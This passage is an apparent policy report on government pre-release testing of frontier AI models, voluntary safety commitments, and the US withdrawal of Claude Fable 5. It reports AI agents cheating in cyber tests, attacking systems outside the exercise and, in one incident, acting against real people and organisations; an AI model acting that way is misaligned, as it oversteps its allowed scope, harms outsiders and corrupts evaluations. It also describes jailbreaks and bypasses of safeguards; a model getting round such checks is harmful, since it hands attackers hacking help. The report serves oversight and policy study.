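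These cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws and that developers will sometimes repair them quickly, but weaker evidence about how safe the systems became. OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had grown substantially stronger. It also said that by the end, developing a universal attack set off so many alerts that the company would probably notice and ban a real attacker. But OpenAI had switched off its account bans for the tests, so UK AISI did not have to evade them. The testers also had inside information that criminals would lack, which probably made some flaws easier to find.

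The institutes published no separate account of the flaws and repairs that outsiders could use to check the companies' versions. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both welcomed the companies' two posts and referred readers to them. This endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies invented the results, but it does not show which findings they left out or whether they fixed everything the testers reported. Both sides also had a reason to present the partnership as a success, since the institutes depend on companies' willingness to cooperate.

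### More companies and harder tests in 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. A spokesperson told the news site Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI now had arrangements with five large American developers, but its role shrank later in the year.

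In return, the government gets information about upcoming models. By May 2026, CAISI had carried out 40-odd evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Many of the evaluations used versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across government could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST said only that the agreements support such testing. It is not publicly known how much classified testing has taken place.

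UK AISI has published more about individual models. In spring 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so before, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. UK AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

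On December 1, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, a simulated company network named Zero Energy. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes UK AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the test to last much longer before a model beat it.

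The result shows a large advance in hacking ability, but the conditions favoured the attacker. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones. However, UK AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

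The NCSC used the findings to warn British organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. It also expected models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on UK AISI's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months. Early access to closed models can therefore give a government time to prepare for models whose safeguards no company will control.

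Government testing has had its own failures. UK AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of cybersecurity tests broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched for solutions online or attacked systems outside the exercise, which can make a model look more capable than it is. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It was not ready to resume most of its evaluation work until about the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating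 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What remained in the developer's hands

The agreements gave governments earlier and deeper access, but developers could still decide which models to offer. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although similar American organisations had received the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

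It is unclear how far this was Anthropic's own choice. The Trump administration's request to withhold new models from UK AISI, made by the Office of the National Cyber Director, became public later that month. A US official described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had reversed its position by October 11, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* (News.at) reports that UK AISI tested Anthropic's next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before their release in November. British testers therefore depend on the consent of American companies and, at least at times, of the American government.

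Developers also have much of the control over how long testers get before a launch. The public record of these periods is patchy.

| Test | Documented testing window | First detailed public account |
|---|---|---|
| New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI and UK AISI | A "limited period" before release, with no number of days | 28 days after release |
| o1, CAISI and UK AISI | A "limited period" before release, with no number of days | 13 days after release |
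| Anthropic's classifiers, CAISI and UK AISI | Repeated tests over about a year, before and after deployment | Anthropic's post of September 12, 2025 |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK AISI | From May 2025 through the launches in July and August | OpenAI's post of September 12, 2025 |
| Security of ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | Early access, then work on the released product; the collaboration took place in July 2025 | OpenAI's post of September 12, 2025 |

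UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 had the longest clearly dated testing period and has the most detailed record of repairs. That may be partly because OpenAI chose to describe the work, but there are good reasons to expect longer tests to find more. UK AISI had time to check whether a repair worked and then look for a way round it. Long testing periods also matter more as models take on longer tasks. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is not enough time for a tester to complete two median-length runs of the Zero Energy exercise one after the other.

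Publication depends on both the government testers and the companies. Most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations have not led to a detailed public report like those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but its first trends report gave combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, UK AISI had published detailed evaluations of only those two models. Some of this secrecy is justified, but outsiders cannot tell from a few examples chosen by the participants how often testers find serious flaws or how often companies leave them unfixed.

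Finally, the developer decides how a finding affects the release. In 2025, government findings led to changes in safeguards, but neither company described delaying or cancelling a launch because of those findings. OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public model had stricter protections against dangerous cybersecurity requests. It did not say that UK AISI's result was the reason for the stricter protections. The model had been on sale for about two weeks when the public learned that it could break into Zero Energy. When the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export controls, a legal power that CAISI's voluntary agreements do not provide.

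## Voluntary commitments, and what companies did with them

CAISI and UK AISI test models before release only because developers let them. Many of those developers had already publicly promised governments that they would test their most capable models, involve outsiders and publish results. The two main sets of promises, neither of which is legally binding, are the commitments companies made to the White House from July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

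### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made the Seoul commitments, and METR counts four more that joined later.

The parts on testing below come from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

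| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those more powerful overall than any model already released | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| What companies test for | Help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; use of tools; self-replication; bias and other risks to society | Severe risks, before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
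| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders, including independent experts | Company staff and outsiders; companies consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate" |
| What companies publish | A report on each significant new public release, with safety evaluations, limitations and red-teaming results | A safety framework by the next summit; how they carry out the commitments; how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part |
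| What they may withhold | Results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose | Details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |

Neither text gives a government the right to test a model or sets a deadline for reporting on a new one. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds each company sets for itself.

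Read literally, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best one on the market, so a company that always stayed just behind the leader would never have had to produce a report. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Under the Seoul text, companies should share with their "home governments", "as appropriate", the details they cannot publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is the US government, so the text gave UK AISI no special claim to Google's models.

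Early signs suggested that companies might be slow to keep such promises. Four developers had agreed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three had still not given UK AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly.

### Two attempts to score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores each of the 16 signatories using only what that company had published by the end of 2024, and excludes leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

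Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. If two careful readers disagree about a quarter of the time on whether a company has met a commitment, the company has plenty of room to interpret the wording in its own favour.

Overall scores averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Half of the companies got credit for external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitments. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with CAISI. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

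These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company can score zero for work it did but did not disclose. Microsoft, for example, got no credit for external red-teaming. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

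At Seoul, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, the severe-risk policies that METR compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks then available against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

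Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Six companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. The scores for outside checks were mostly low:

| What the framework might promise | Best scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders review or help design the company's capability evaluations | None above 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the capability evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
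| Outsiders verify the safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders audit the company | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| The company will not interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% for all twelve |

Even the two companies that scored on third-party replication, in which outsiders repeat a company's capability evaluations, still decided whether to allow it. Anthropic's audits check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safe.

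Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic did a third of what it should have done. They also scored documents, and companies can do more or less than they write down. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers much deeper access than these scores suggest, but little in their frameworks obliged them to do so again. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring.

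### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, with the release. On April 2, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether UK AISI or CAISI had evaluated the model, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models.

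The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and the product was ready for full launch. But Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

Google then released the documentation in stages, starting with a short model card 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would follow with the final version of the model family. On April 28, it expanded the card to 17 pages, adding results from specific evaluations that showed significant but not yet dangerous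 improvements in areas including hacking. The new card mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

On August 29, 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*. PauseAI UK is a campaign group, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. The signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which government agencies and independent bodies test each model and when.

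Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The spokesperson described the checks as part of Google's development process, which could suggest that UK AISI tested the model before release, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the public release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

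Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. There is no evidence that it skipped its own tests before release, and the Seoul text did not oblige it to give the model to British officials. It eventually published the kind of report it had promised the White House, which had set no deadline. But the report came out weeks after the model, too late to help the public judge the release beforehand.

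The parliamentarians had a stronger case under paragraph VIII. Google took five months to say publicly that UK AISI had received the model, and did so in answer to journalists. Even so, Google could point out that the paragraph sets no deadline.

OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

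Google has since published more, including a separate document on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). In May 2026, the company signed its testing agreement with CAISI. But the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, provides for outside involvement only "where required or appropriate", so Google still decides when to involve outsiders unless a law or contract requires it.

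### How a promise escapes enforcement

The dispute over Gemini ended without a ruling because nobody was responsible for making one. A company can control a voluntary promise at every stage, beginning with the wording. The White House negotiated its text with the companies, but the Seoul commitments left each company to write its own framework and decide how much risk was too much. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that documented how the company had set that limit.

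The company then decides what the words mean, as Google did with "experimental". In 2025, OpenAI did not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". This was a reasonable reading of promises about the most advanced models, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. A weaker model may also add little new risk. But OpenAI itself decided that the model was exempt, and nobody else had the authority to overrule it.

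Each company also writes its own reports. Outsiders could see that reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were missing, but they cannot easily tell whether a published report leaves out a bad result. An outside tester could reveal an omission, but none of the 12 frameworks includes a promise to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

Finally, the company can change the promise. The Seoul text allows this if the company publishes its reasons. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also let them take their rivals' conduct into account. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if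 another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections.

Some revisions to voluntary commitments are sensible, since a threshold that looked right in 2023 may turn out to be based on the wrong measure. But companies often publish no record of what they changed and why, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company fixed a mistake or weakened its commitment.

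Rost (2026) concludes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies fail three tests: whether outsiders can see what a company did, whether a competent body can make it justify itself, and whether that body can impose a consequence. This is one analyst's rating, and it is slightly too harsh on the first test, because questions from journalists and parliamentarians got Google to reveal when UK AISI had received its model.

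The other two tests fit the Gemini case well. Google answered a letter from 60 legislators through press statements, and no committee or regulator enforced the commitments. The only penalty was bad publicity, which probably hurts less when several competitors have done the same.

### What the promises achieved

Defenders of voluntary promises can argue that they work quickly. A law can take years to pass and applies in one jurisdiction, while 16 companies from several countries agreed to the Seoul commitments on a single day. The first company safety policy appeared in September 2023. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 there were 12. The White House commitments also outlasted the Biden administration, which had obtained them. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew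 the companies' promises, and the White House reached a new accord in September 2026.

Safety policies spread among companies, but good practices spread much less. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who can overrule a release decision and who audits the company. Copying the best provisions there would give a score of 75%, against a median of 20%.

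It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It may have done so because of the summit, or planned to publish anyway.

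Defenders of voluntary commitments also argue that promises prepare the way for laws. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. California and the European Union have since built safety frameworks into their rules, which supports this argument. Companies had shown they could write such documents, so legislators did not have to invent the idea. But a law that holds a company to its own framework gives the company a reason to write that framework vaguely.

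Voluntary promises do not always lead to a law, as Britain shows. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became the minister responsible for AI, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. In February 2025, the press reported that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align itself with the Trump administration. When the parliamentarians wrote to Google that August, they could cite only the company's promises.

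## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn by the US government three days after release

The British parliamentarians who objected to Google's conduct had no power over its model. On June 12, 2026, the US government found a way to exert that kind of power over Anthropic, and by that night Claude Fable 5 was offline for every customer. Several outside groups, including UK AISI, had tested the model's safeguards by attacking them before it went on sale. The withdrawal followed a new finding that emerged after the release, and the company and the government disagreed about how serious it was.

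### From Mythos to Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. Only organisations that defend important software and infrastructure could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 organisations had access before June 9, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

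UK AISI's results supported this caution. Besides succeeding against the simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done by June. UK AISI judged that the model could attack a small, weakly protected business network once it had a foothold. The simulations had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of what it could do against well-run networks.

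Anthropic hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and on June 9 it decided it had them. It released one underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. The safeguards on Fable 5 had to block powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, without the browser's full defences in place. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then offered to the public.

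Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

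Anthropic deliberately set the system to block many harmless requests, which it calls its "safety margin". In the earlier example of a detective novel, the system would refuse every question about the last three chapters. Someone who got past the filter would then probably learn what happened at the funeral, but not who the murderer was.

### Who tested the safeguards before release

The system card records these attempts to get past the cybersecurity safeguards:

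| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours; after about two more days, some multi-step malicious work, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two successes, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; no successes |
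| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A method that produced a working Firefox attack and took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards; no universal jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | No compliance with harmful single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

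The bug bounties are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Most also attacked a different model with similar but not identical safeguards.

UK AISI's result was the most worrying. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but UK AISI found a partial way through in less time. The institute cautioned that its testing window had been compressed and that the hours it took did not measure the safeguards' relative strength. It was still trying to extend the attack to longer tasks when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That was accurate, but it left out what the launch announcement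 had disclosed, that UK AISI had made progress towards one.

The US government's part in the testing is harder to establish. Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private groups to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but its system card's account of those tests names no US agency. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, places a government preview of the model shortly after June 2, which would have left officials less than a week with it before the launch.

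It is also unclear what officials concluded. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. The accounts differ on whether the government approved the release or only did not object, and both come from Anthropic's side.

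### The call from Amazon

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon took the finding to senior officials. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

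The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's leaders told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

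This sounded complacent to officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly said that the administration asked Anthropic to repair the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

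In both accounts, Fable 5 was still online when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with weaker models. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

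Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether the same method could produce more dangerous outputs. Anthropic said the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but outsiders had little means of checking. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party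 had validated the claims.

The exploit code also seems to be something Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, even if many other models could have written it. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic said that Fable 5 should let people find simple flaws but block exploit development and the automatic generation of exploits. In its June 12 statement, the company mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

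Officials raised several concerns, and each called for a different remedy. Sacks spoke of a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, which suggests that Anthropic needed better safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, which is a reason to check who the customers are. Another official set a condition that Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable 5, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

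### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere.

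American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to turn both models off for everyone, including Americans. Officials may have wanted this result, since they had asked for a complete withdrawal earlier that day.

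Lawyers doubted that the rules applied this broadly. The letter was based on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was among the more sympathetic commentators. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and distinguished three things that the government might be trying to control:

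- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign staff and hardly anyone else.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters do not work, which was the very point in dispute.
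- **Any use of the model.** This matches the order most closely and has the weakest support, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

The law firm Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote access to software as outside export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. Using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

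The government could reply that using a model can reveal the technology behind it. In "distillation", someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

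On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the controls lifted.

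On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, he cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

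Mythos 5, which lacked cybersecurity safeguards, had therefore returned before Fable 5, which had them. That order is reasonable if officials were worried about unknown users, but makes little sense if they cared only about the jailbreak. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it gives no date for the tests of the old safeguards. The order is hard to understand if CAISI already held that view before June 12, but if CAISI tested the old safeguards only afterwards,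 the government acted before its own experts had finished their work.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced the model's return. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

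| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Give government partners its most advanced models in areas relevant to national security, with their safeguards, before broad release; assign staff to help the testers | How long testers get, and what happens if they object |
| Information about safeguards | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify officials; share new safeguards for testing; share threat reports before publishing them | Which jailbreaks count as significant, and how quickly officials will hear of them |
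| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide a "significant" amount of computing power | How much |
| A common standard | Work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Who decides whether a model meets it |

The first two commitments would help if another flaw appeared after release, because officials would already know the model and have a contact at the company. But they are voluntary, like the White House and Seoul commitments. Anthropic's announcement also includes no matching commitment from the government to share its own findings or to explain itself before restricting another model.

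### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates jailbreaks from CJS-0, for a finding that is only informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Jailbreaks are scored on four measures. The last column applies each measure to Amazon's finding, based on what Anthropic, Moussouris and Sacks have said about it.

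| Measure | What it covers | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's evidence; high on Sacks's account |
| Breadth | How many different targets or hacking tasks it works on | Several vulnerabilities, but apparently a narrow range of tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Uncertain: the prompting seems to have been simple, but only one flaw led to exploit code |
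| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Probably high, if ordinary questions from a defender were enough |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, whatever the other scores. So on Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led the government to withdraw Fable 5 should be rated CJS-0, the lowest level.

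Stopping at zero is sensible because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

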